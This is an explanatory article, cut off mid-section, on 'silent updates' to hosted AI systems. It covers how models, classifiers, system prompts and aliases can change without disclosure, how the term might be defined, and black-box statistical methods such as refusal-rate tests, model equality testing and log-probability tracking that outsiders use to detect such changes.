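# Silent updates to deployed AI systems: what counts as one, and whether outsiders can tell

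## The parts of a deployed AI system and the names of its versions

A silent update is a material change that a company makes to an AI system already in use without publicly disclosing which version changed and on what date. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a preprint on what AI companies publish about their systems after launch, gave the term this meaning. These systems run on the company's own machines. A person types into a chatbot, or a program sends text through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers), and an answer comes back. The user cannot see what happens in between, and the provider (the company that develops and serves the model) can change any of it from one hour to the next.

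Silent updates matter because people rely on earlier tests. Providers test a model before release and publish the results, often in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall point out that regulators, researchers and businesses that build on the model increasingly use those results as evidence of how it behaves. But a safety evaluation describes the system as it was when it was tested. If the provider later retrains the model or loosens a filter, the published results may no longer match the system people use.

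### From request to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a medicine. In a typical system, a safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, first scores the question for risk and can block it or send it elsewhere. The system then automatically chooses which model will answer, perhaps a cheap, fast one for easy questions and a slower one for hard ones. This step is called routing. Some providers also route a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is known as fallback.

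The provider's software then combines the question with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on tone, format and rules and is normally hidden from the user. *Foundation Model Versioning*, an entry in an AI risk catalogue from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, warns that changing the system prompt can change the answers even when the user's words stay the same.

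A tokenizer cuts the combined text into numbered pieces, which go into the model. The model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. It uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, given the pieces so far. Sampling software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The model may call tools while producing an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer documentation for the company's flagship model, lists ten tools, including web search, file search, a code interpreter and computer control. Search is a form of retrieval, in which outside software fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input, so whoever runs the search engine also decides part of what the model reads. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs its own search engine and filters out spam and low-quality AI-written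 pages, according to its *Change Log* (2026). Making that filter stricter or looser could change an answer even if the model stayed the same.

Serving settings can also change a model's output. The best known is quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so weights that differed slightly in the original can end up equal. This rounding slightly shifts the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. If two words were nearly tied, the model may now pick a different one, and the rest of the answer will build on that word.

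Finally, a second classifier may check the answer and withhold it. In November 2026, DeepSeek began offering API customers an optional check that reviews both input and output and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. OpenAI's milder option, introduced in June 2026, lets developers request moderation scores for the input and output alongside the answer, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

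Not every deployment has all these parts, and the order varies. In *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference*, Skelton (2026) adds three more that can change while the name stays the same, namely the software that runs the weights, the generation of graphics chip, and the choice of region or replica. His list is useful, but he writes for DigitalOcean, which sells hosting for AI models, and he gives no counts to support his claim that most of these parts change regularly.

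### Changes to the model, the system and the surface

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after launch into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization. The system layer covers most of what surrounds the weights, including system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing, tokenizers and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API, and switching from one model to another in the middle of a conversation.

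A single announced update can affect more than one layer. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview of its V4-Flash model with an official version. The company changed the model layer by redoing only the post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model follows instructions and carries out tasks. The architecture and size stayed the same. The update also created a difference at the surface, because only the API received the new version while the app and the website kept their existing models. A researcher who tested the app that week would therefore have learned nothing about the new weights.

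One example of a change at the system layer is an update to OpenAI's web search tool for developers, which became able to return images alongside text on 9 June 2026. The announcement mentioned no new model, and the change did not require one.

Quantization is harder to assign to a layer. It changes the model's weights, which is reason enough to put it in the model layer, but the company that applies it is often an inference host, which serves models developed by others. Abraham and Bucknall found the open model gpt-oss-120b on two such hosts. Together AI stated that it served the weights in a 4-bit format, while Groq did not disclose the precision. A customer who switches between them sees the same model name but may get somewhat different answers.

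Current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, but Abraham and Bucknall say many changes happen in the system layer. A duty to report new weights, for example, would not cover a rewritten system prompt.

### Family name, alias and snapshot

Models have three kinds of name, which often look alike. A family name, such as "GPT-5", refers to a product line. A snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version.

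Aliases are convenient because developers get improvements without changing their code. Some aliases are meant to change targets regularly. OpenAI keeps one, chat-latest, for people who want to try the model ChatGPT currently runs, and it announced new targets on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. In May and June OpenAI described the target as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but in August it described the target as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

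A model name's form does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put a date in each snapshot's identifier and offer shorter aliases as well. The alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, and in 2025 Anthropic said that it typically moved such aliases within a week of a new release. The company dropped the dates with the next generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although it looks like an alias, and calls mistaking it for an alias a common misconception. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra is also both the model's general name in the API and the only snapshot OpenAI lists for it.

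A version number in a model's name also doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Since 10 September 2026, DeepSeek has sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, a newer model with a new architecture, because it retired the old model but kept the name working for compatibility.

Some developers are confused about how aliases relate to snapshots. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked when gpt-4o began pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The thread offers a list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to, but the list doesn't include the dates they took effect. In *Clarification needed*, another developer had been notified that gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 would shut down in December 2026 and could not tell whether the alias gpt-5-mini would also shut down.

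Controls on randomness can also be mistaken for a way to fix the version. Many APIs let a developer set the "temperature" to zero or supply a seed, a number that starts the random choices from the same point, so that repeated requests give more similar answers. Abraham and Bucknall stress that these settings reduce variation within one snapshot. The provider can still replace that snapshot while they are in use.

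### One name, ten releases: deepseek-chat

The clearest example of a moving alias is deepseek-chat, which was the standard name for requesting DeepSeek's general model for about two years. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. The dates and figures below come from DeepSeek.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
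| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on a test of following instructions up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on a mathematics benchmark up from 55.0% to 71.0% |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | General and coding models merged into one |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on another mathematics benchmark up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, API unchanged |
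| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on AIME, a mathematics competition, up from 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model for both quick answers and extended reasoning |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Upgrade, no scores in the entry |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Upgrade, no scores in the entry |

These steps came at irregular intervals, and some were small repairs while others brought in a different model. Someone who tested deepseek-chat on 21 September 2025 tested V3.1. Eight days later the same name returned V3.2-Exp, with Terminus in between. The figures mostly improved, but that helps little if a business had tuned its instructions to the way the older model behaved. A test result from May 2024 is also very weak evidence about the model of December 2025.

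Until August 2025, the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner referred to separate models. From V3.1 on, both referred to the same model, and the only difference was that extended reasoning was off for deepseek-chat and on for deepseek-reasoner.

DeepSeek gave every release a version name and a date in its public log, so none of the ten is a silent update. But a caller who watches only the name in the request sees no sign of a change. In April 2026 the company pointed deepseek-chat to V4-Flash and said the name would stop working on 24 July. It introduced the successor name, deepseek-flash, with V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and also moved that name to a newer build on 17 October.

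### Why a fixed snapshot does not fix the whole system

The usual remedy is to "pin" a snapshot by requesting it by its exact identifier. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. Pinning does keep the weights the same, but those weights don't include a classifier, which is a separate model with its own weights, or a system prompt, which is text that the provider's software adds to each request.

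Suppose the input classifier gives the question about the medicine a risk score of 0.4, and the provider blocks anything above 0.5. The question passes and the model answers it. If the provider lowers the limit to 0.3, the system refuses the same question before it reaches the model, even though the model's weights have not changed.

Anthropic is unusually direct about this in its documentation. It states that the weights stay fixed for each identifier but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally causing differences in behaviour that it calls "minor" but does not quantify. It tells developers who notice an unexpected difference under a stable identifier that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause. On the same page, Anthropic says it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier, which is consistent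 with its other statement only if "configuration" excludes the router and the classifiers. Anthropic does not specify whether the system prompt counts as configuration.

OpenAI has published examples of such changes with different effects. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs the model, and said the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns pictures into input for the model. The fix could improve some answers about images, though the model's name stayed the same.

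Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on the two, as Abraham and Bucknall note. Adding such a filter on one host can change the system's behavior just as much from one day to the next, without any change to the model.

### The older meaning of "silent update"

In ordinary software, "silent update" has long meant an update that installs itself without asking the user. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) studied the practice in web browsers. Google's Chrome checked for a new version every five hours, downloaded and installed it in the background, and switched to it at the next restart. Users could not turn this off. The paper, whose first author worked at Google, recommended silent updates to other software makers because old versions carry known security holes,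 and in mid-2008 about 45% of internet users were browsing with an outdated version.

Chrome installed its updates silently, but its version number remained easy to find. The browser also sent that number to every website it visited, which let Duebendorfer and Frei count versions in Google's server logs. They observed that most web applications, which run on the provider's servers, changed often and showed users no version number, and they thought users had no need to care. Hosted AI models follow the same practice.

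An update can therefore be silent in the sense that users aren't asked to approve it, even if they can find out about it. DeepSeek upgraded deepseek-chat without asking callers, as Google updated Chrome without asking its users, but anyone who looked could find out which version of either was running. If a provider tightens a safety classifier and publishes nothing, there is no version number to look up.

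## What makes an update silent

Abraham and Bucknall give two definitions of "silent update", which differ on some cases. In their main text, a silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects how it behaves towards users and comes without "corresponding public disclosure". In their table of terms for scoring companies, it is any "behavioral or system change" that no disclosure ties to "a specific named version and effective date".

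The table definition covers every update that is silent under the text definition, and some others. It doesn't require the change to be material, so even a trivial one can count. Its standard for the announcement is also stricter, so an update announced only vaguely can still be silent.

A third wording, in the abstract, describes changes made without public disclosure, a version increment or re-evaluation. In the main text, an update is similarly exempt if it comes with public documentation, versioning information or re-evaluation. Read literally, any one of these is enough, so a provider could keep an update from counting as silent by giving the model a new version number without explaining what changed.

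Some invented cases show the difference. Suppose a provider runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

| What the provider does | Text definition | Table definition |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces some server software, with almost no effect on answers, and publishes nothing | Not silent | Silent |
| Makes the chatbot refuse more questions about doses and mentions this in a blog post, without a version or date | Probably not silent | Silent |
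| Retrains the model and gives it a new version number, but publishes no notes or date | Not silent | Silent |
| Tightens a safety classifier so that it blocks many questions about doses, and publishes nothing | Silent | Silent |
| Tightens the classifier and publishes a notice with the affected version and the date | Not silent | Not silent |

It makes sense to judge a particular update by the text's materiality requirement and the table's version and date requirements. Without the materiality requirement, the server software change in the first row would count as a silent update, which would make the term nearly useless. Without the version and date requirements, the blog post in the second row would count as disclosure, even though a hospital that tested the chatbot last month could not tell from the post whether its results still apply. The table definition probably omits materiality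 because it is meant for scoring documents. A rater can check whether a notice has a date but cannot measure the effect of an unpublished change.

### A change to a deployed system

A change is a difference in one service between two points in time. Azure's version of GPT-5 has filters that OpenAI's own API lacks, but this doesn't count as a change because they are two separate services. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a philosophical paper on how people cope with updated AI systems, also distinguishes variation over time from variation between copies.

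A different answer does not prove that the system changed. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the model's calculations. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) regrouped the requests sent to an unchanged model, and 11–21% of its answers in open-ended chat changed in substance.

Taken literally, the table's phrase "behavioral or system change" includes changes that the provider did not make. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a medicine, and the chatbot's search tool finds the news. The chatbot now gives a different answer about the dose, which is a behavioural change without a dated notice, although the provider has done nothing. The text definition excludes this case because it requires a change to the deployed system. If the provider changed which websites the search tool could use, that would count.

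Abraham and Bucknall limit the term to hosted services. A developer cannot remotely alter a copy of a model's weights that someone has downloaded. But silent updates are still possible when an inference host serves those weights, because the host can change the precision or the surrounding software at any time.

### A material effect

People can easily disagree about whether a change was material. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that materiality depends on who uses the system and for what, so technical measurement alone cannot determine it. They add that a threshold is useful because notifying users of every change would overload them with information of little value.

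If the definition includes only material changes, however, someone has to decide whether a change was large enough to count, and often only the provider has the information to assess an unpublished change. A provider that considers a change minor will publish nothing, so outsiders will have no description of it to use in disputing that judgement.

### What counts as disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall consider only what outsiders can see, such as documentation, terms of service and standard API responses. Even a careful internal log of every change does not make an update public.

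They do not discuss how specific an announcement must be beyond the version and date. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, had to answer that question for AI companies' safety frameworks, which commit a company to tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Zhu looked for changes to these commitments and checked whether the company had pointed them out. Only a company's own publications counted. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

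Zhu classed a change as announced if the company's published account identified it, partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general area but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account did not identify it at all. A separate category covered companies that published no account.

Zhu found that 64% of material changes were silent if partial announcements counted as silence, and 30% if they did not. An AI model did the first round of classification and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

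"We have improved our safety filters" would be a partial announcement. By the definition in the table, the update is still silent because the announcement includes no version or date.

An honest and precise notice can still misdescribe an update, because training a model to behave differently on one subject often changes its behavior on others. Usama and Qadir trained models for a stated purpose, such as medicine or a new policy, and then checked where their decisions changed. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell within the stated area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's decisions outside medicine. Average accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these changes. These were research models answering mostly multiple-choice questions, and commercial updates may have smaller side effects.

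Suppose a provider publishes a dated notice that version 3.2 is better at medicine, but the update also changes many answers about law. The update is not silent under the table definition. The text definition is less clear about this case, because it requires "corresponding" disclosure and the notice does not mention law. It seems better to call the notice incomplete than to call the update silent, because the provider may not know about the side effects, and a lawyer who sees the version and date at least knows to repeat any earlier tests.

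### The version and the date

The version shows which earlier results a change affects. Naming the version is simple when a provider replaces one snapshot with another. It is harder for a safety classifier, which may have no public name and may check requests for a dozen models. The provider could give the classifier its own version number or list the models it protects. A notice that "our filters" changed on 2 May does neither, so it would not meet the definition in the table, even though it gives a date.

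The date given in a notice has to be the day the change took effect, which may differ from the day of the announcement. Suppose a provider changes a model on 2 May and posts a notice on 10 May without mentioning the earlier date. A researcher who tested the model on 5 May would wrongly think they had tested the old version. Whether a late notice can make up for the days without one is a separate question.

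Providers also often introduce a change gradually, first to a few users and then to everyone. During the rollout, two people who ask the same question may reach different systems. A notice can cover this by giving the rollout's first and last day, although users still won't know which system answered them in between.

### Noticing, reading and verifying

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the key issue is whether outside parties can "observe and track" changes over time. This could mean being able to notice that the system behaves differently, read about a change, or verify that the system they are using matches what they read.

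Outsiders can notice a change without the provider's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company, and identified 37 suspected changes. They asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers had good evidence of a change, but their method could not show whether the model or the infrastructure had changed.

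Developers can learn of a change without running tests if there is a notice and they trust whoever wrote it. DeepSeek's log entry for V3.1, for example, takes a minute to read and includes the version and date. A developer would need far longer to detect the new model from its answers alone.

Verifying is the hardest. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, express the goal as a formula. For every request x, they require

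D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

Here M* is the model the customer contracted for and S is whatever actually answers. Each produces a probability distribution over possible answers, and D measures the distance between the two distributions. ε allows for harmless differences caused by batching and hardware. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model violates the condition if D exceeds ε.

A customer who sees only individual answers cannot check this condition. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found only one that a customer can use alone to check it. It compares the API's answers with those from a reference copy of the weights. For a closed model, the customer has no reference copy and can only compare the API's answers with its past ones. This again shows that something changed, but not whether the model matches the provider's description.

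Other methods need the provider's cooperation. Some recompute part of an answer, but according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026) they require the weights, the full input and the random seed, which a customer of a closed API never has. Others use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can certify which program is running inside it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how this certificate could let a third party confirm that a specific model produced a given answer. Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but do not offer it through their main AI model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature.

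Even a technical proof may establish less than the customer wants to know. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attaching receipts to API answers, distinguishes between showing which program ran and showing who vouched for an answer. A receipt from the provider makes it harder for the provider to deny later that an answer came from its service, but the customer still has to trust the provider about which model produced it.

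The closest working example that Abraham and Bucknall found is Replicate, an inference host that identifies each deployment by a content hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the deployment's files, and changing even one bit of them produces a different code. Someone who recorded the hash during a test can request the same deployment later. Abraham and Bucknall consider this enough to verify that the two deployments are identical, but the user still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

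### When outsiders detect a change or cannot verify a notice

An update that the provider never announces is still silent if outsiders detect it, even if hourly tests establish roughly when it happened. The phrase "observe and track" might suggest otherwise, but under both definitions an update is silent unless the provider discloses it.

An update that the provider does not disclose should count as silent even if researchers detect it and publish the exact hour of the change. Detection rarely reveals which part of the system changed, and only people who run tests or read about them learn of the change. If detection made an update no longer silent, the same conduct by a provider would be silent or not depending on whether a research group had the money to monitor that model.

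Neither definition treats an announced update as silent, even if nobody can verify the announcement. If an update had to be verifiable to not count as silent, every update by the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied would be silent, because none of them lets outsiders check that the system being served is the one described in its safety evaluation. The term would then no longer distinguish DeepSeek, which publishes a dated log, from a provider that publishes nothing. Abraham and Bucknall use a separate term, "verification gap", for outsiders' inability to check.

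Zhu found a similar situation with a document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. It has an itemised list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company withdrew the three earlier texts. Readers can see what Anthropic reports as changed but cannot compare it with the originals.

An unverifiable notice may be false. A provider that announces a change and never makes it has not made a silent update, because nothing changed. If a provider announces a faster model and also loosens a safety classifier without mentioning it, the change to the classifier is a silent update.

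Disclosure and detectability can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Outsiders can detect the change | Outsiders cannot detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider discloses the version and date** | Not silent. In March 2025 DeepSeek published a dated entry for V3-0324, which also scored much higher in mathematics. | Not silent, but readers depend on the provider's word. A provider gives dated notice that a classifier for a named model now blocks one rare kind of request. |
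| **Provider does not disclose them** | Silent if material. A provider retrains a model, and tests show clearly different answers under the same name. | Silent if material. A provider makes the same change to the classifier without giving notice. |

The line between the rows depends only on what the provider publishes, but the line between the columns moves as testing improves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrated, on 131 endpoints, a cheaper method that needs only the text of the answers, so it can also cover services that do not reveal the model's probabilities.

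A change can materially affect users and still be undetectable, because each user sees only part of the effect. Someone whose question a new classifier blocks sees a refusal and cannot tell that the same question would have passed a week earlier.

### Disclosure to a regulator or to customers

A provider may tell only a regulator about a change. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send each update of their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. Both rules cover frameworks rather than running systems, but they show that a rule can require either private or public disclosure.

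Under either definition, an update that a provider reports only to a regulator is silent, because the disclosure is not public. A confidential report can include details that would help attackers if published, and the regulator can demand changes. But a hospital or researcher relying on an old test learns nothing from it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) similarly warns that more company disclosures in general now happen privately, and that these cannot create the trust that public transparency does. The clearest description of such an update is "disclosed only to the regulator", because "silent" alone could suggest that the provider told no one.

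Notices to customers are harder to classify. Abraham and Bucknall count standard API responses as public, even though a person needs an account to receive them. By the same reasoning, a notice that any ordinary account holder can read should count as public. An email to a few large customers should not, because it leaves out other developers and the people who use those customers' products. Abraham and Bucknall score developer notifications and public changelogs separately.

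Software security offers a precedent for telling a small group before the public. *The Sound of Silence*, a 2020 study of the Linux operating system, describes how developers secretly share fixes for highly critical flaws with the companies that distribute Linux, so they can prepare updates before attackers learn of the flaws. It argues that public discussion should follow once the secrecy period ends. An AI provider closing a dangerous loophole could make the same case for briefly delaying public disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall's definitions contain no such exception, so the update would be silent during the delay even if the delay were justified.

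### Systems that learn continuously

The requirement for a named version assumes that a system stays the same for a while and then changes, but some systems could learn from their users continuously. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it is no longer the model that evaluators tested, although nobody released an update. By contrast, a chatbot that remembers a user's name stores the name as text, without changing its weights.

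The text definition could miss such a change. Suppose users often insist that they have a good reason for a request, and each conversation makes the assistant very slightly less likely to refuse. No single step has a material effect, but a million steps together may. The table definition, by contrast, would require a version and a date for every step, in a log too long for anyone to read.

If a developer says only that "this model learns from its users", an evaluator knows that the system will change but can't tell how much it has changed since the last test. One practical solution would be to save a numbered copy at fixed intervals and publish how its behaviour differs from the previous copy. Each new copy would then work like an ordinary update.

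The Oxford initiative suggests logging what the system has learned, limiting how far it may move from its tested state, and evaluating it again if it exceeds those limits. Usama and Qadir propose similar limits for separate updates. The developer declares in advance which kinds of requests an update may affect, and a statistical test limits how often decisions change on other kinds. The limits for successive updates can be combined into one limit for the system's lifetime. The EU's AI Act and the US medical device regulator already accept some changes that a company specified beforehand.

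The problem is still mostly hypothetical for the most advanced models. The Oxford initiative wrote in January 2026 that continuous learning had not yet reached them at scale.

### Changes that nobody meant to hide

Neither definition mentions intent. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score in their study reflects missing public information and is not evidence of misconduct or deception. A provider may forget to write a notice, or one team may change a filter without telling the team that keeps the changelog. The provider may also not know about the change. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times. Chauvin and colleagues recount that two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

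A definition of a silent update can sensibly leave out intent, because outsiders can rarely establish it and it makes no difference to someone relying on an old test. Intent does matter for blame. A provider cannot announce a fault it has not discovered, so calling the resulting change a silent update means that it was not publicly announced and does not by itself imply blame.

### Drift, silent patches and other related terms

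"Drift" usually means that a system's behaviour changes over time, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone announced it. The behaviour of deepseek-chat drifted a long way over ten releases, but none of them was silent. The word also suggests slow, unplanned change, while many updates are deliberate and take effect on a particular day.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, calls it "documentation drift" when documents no longer match the current system. Silent updates cause this, but announced updates can too, if the company leaves an outdated system card in place.

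"Undocumented change" is the term closest in meaning to "silent update". In *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the research group tairc uses it for changes that users cannot connect to a version, a release history and a record of how test results differ. The "debt" in the title is the later work of finding out which old results still hold. "Undocumented" can mislead, because a provider may have excellent internal records of a change it never made public.

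"Update opacity" is a different problem, in which a user cannot explain why a system now gives a different answer to the same question. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that this can happen even when information about the update exists. A doctor may have access to the documentation but no time to read it during an emergency, or it may be too technical to help. Better disclosure alone may therefore not fix update opacity.

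"Silent patch" is an older term from software security. *Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches* (Tang, Kim and Tian, 2023) applies it to security fixes released without a full public advisory, such as an entry in the CVE catalogue of known flaws. Guidelines often recommend this silence because labelling a change as a security fix also shows attackers where to look. But silence can also put users at risk. According to *Fixseeker* (2025), developers fixed a critical Linux flaw in March 2017 but disclosed it only in September, leaving users who had not installed the fix exposed for six months. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) notes that silence may also be accidental.

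Silent fixes in open-source software are an imperfect comparison for AI updates, because the changed code is public and a skilled reader can work out what it fixes. A user of a hosted AI system receives the change automatically but cannot inspect it. The security argument also justifies only partial secrecy, since a provider can publish which version of a filter changed and when without revealing how to get around it.

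### Why there is no count of silent updates

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure practices, such as whether a company has a changelog and whether its safety reports name an exact version. They did not count silent updates. A company with good practices might still leave out an important change, even in a month when a company with poor practices changed nothing.

They suggest several measures for future work, including the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry and the ratio of changes made to changes documented. Both would require continuous monitoring. The ratio is especially hard to calculate because it requires the total number of changes, which outsiders do not know.

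Zhu could calculate a rate for safety frameworks because the old and new texts were usually both available, so anyone could list the differences and check which ones the company had mentioned. Outsiders have no such texts to compare for hosted AI systems. The 37 changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected are closer to a count, but they come from a limited set of endpoints, and the method cannot show whether each change mattered to users.

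## Finding out from outside whether a system has changed

Someone who suspects a silent update can check, without the provider's help, whether the system's answers have changed. The usual method is a black-box test, which uses only requests and answers. Whether the change was silent depends on what the provider published.

### A refusal test, step by step

Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot has begun to refuse more questions about medicines. The tester writes 500 such questions and keeps them fixed, because a new set could itself change the refusal rate. The model name, temperature and choice of website or API also stay the same. The tester sends all 500 questions, stores the answers, and repeats this a few weeks later, counting refusals by the same rule both times.

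In the first period the chatbot refuses 20 questions (4%), and in the second it refuses 35 (7%). An unchanged chatbot would also give somewhat different counts, since its answers vary at random. The standard calculation therefore starts from the assumption that nothing changed. In that case both periods share one refusal rate, and the best estimate of it is 55 refusals in 1,000 answers, or 0.055. The test statistic, z, divides the observed difference by the typical size of a chance difference:

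z = (0.07 − 0.04) / √(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.030 / 0.0144 ≈ 2.1

An unchanged chatbot would produce a z at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This percentage is the p-value. Testers commonly report a change when it falls below 5%, so this result would just qualify. A p-value of 4% does not mean there is a 96% chance that the provider changed something.

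The test can also miss a real change. If the true refusal rate rose from 4% to 7%, a test with 500 questions per period would detect the change at the 5% significance level only about 55% of the time. Finding no change is therefore weak evidence that the system stayed the same.

It helps to keep the individual answers as well as the totals, because they can provide far stronger evidence of a change. Suppose the chatbot refused the same 20 questions again, plus 15 it had answered before. If switches in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 15 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006.

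### From test scores to whole answers

A tester can compare almost any feature of a system's answers, and early studies compared scores on standard tasks. Before chatbots were common, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant shifts in a third of the commercial machine-learning APIs they tested. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2024), they found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour, according to Leshin, Shah and colleagues in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026).

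Chauvin and colleagues criticise the ChatGPT study for needing thousands of requests and for comparing versions that were explicitly different. The second point matters more here, because a difference between two named versions is evidence that ChatGPT changed, but not that OpenAI changed a model without disclosing it. Scores can also mislead. If grading software accepts only a bare number and the model starts to answer in full sentences, its score falls even though its mathematics is as good as before.

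Frequent testing on standard tasks is also expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole answers instead, which removes the need for a grader. Their test asks whether answers from two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The two sources can be one API at different times. For each prompt, the statistic is

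MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the first period, z and z′ are two from the second, and E is the average over many pairs. k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the system has not changed, answers from different periods match as often as answers from the same period, so the terms cancel and the result is close to zero.

To get a p-value, the tester can use a permutation test: pool the answers from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the statistic. The tester does this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that gave a statistic at least as large as the one from the actual periods.

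With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against alterations such as quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same method to detect quantization in smaller models, and its power stayed below 20%.

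Stability Monitor, the system that Leshin and colleagues built, also compares answers. It sends 800 short requests, which together make one "fingerprint" of the endpoint, and converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers. For each prompt it then calculates the energy distance between the old vectors X and the new vectors Y:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two vectors. The reasoning is the same as for MMD, with distances in place of matches. The system adds up the results for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

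### Using the probabilities behind a single word

A model's text output reveals only part of what the model calculated. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and an update lowers it to 55%, a tester needs hundreds of answers to notice the change. If the API returns the probabilities, the tester can see the shift almost at once.

Chauvin and colleagues use this in log-probability tracking. They send the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests in each period. The test statistic is the average absolute change across all n tokens:

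S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

where ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods.

The team tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five open models. They scored it by the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a multiple-choice algebra test and 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of further training on one example. However, it only works where log probabilities are available, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI companies' models, returned them.

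*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which shares several authors with that work, gets around this by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. It calls them border inputs and names the method B3IT. A model gives each token a score z, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

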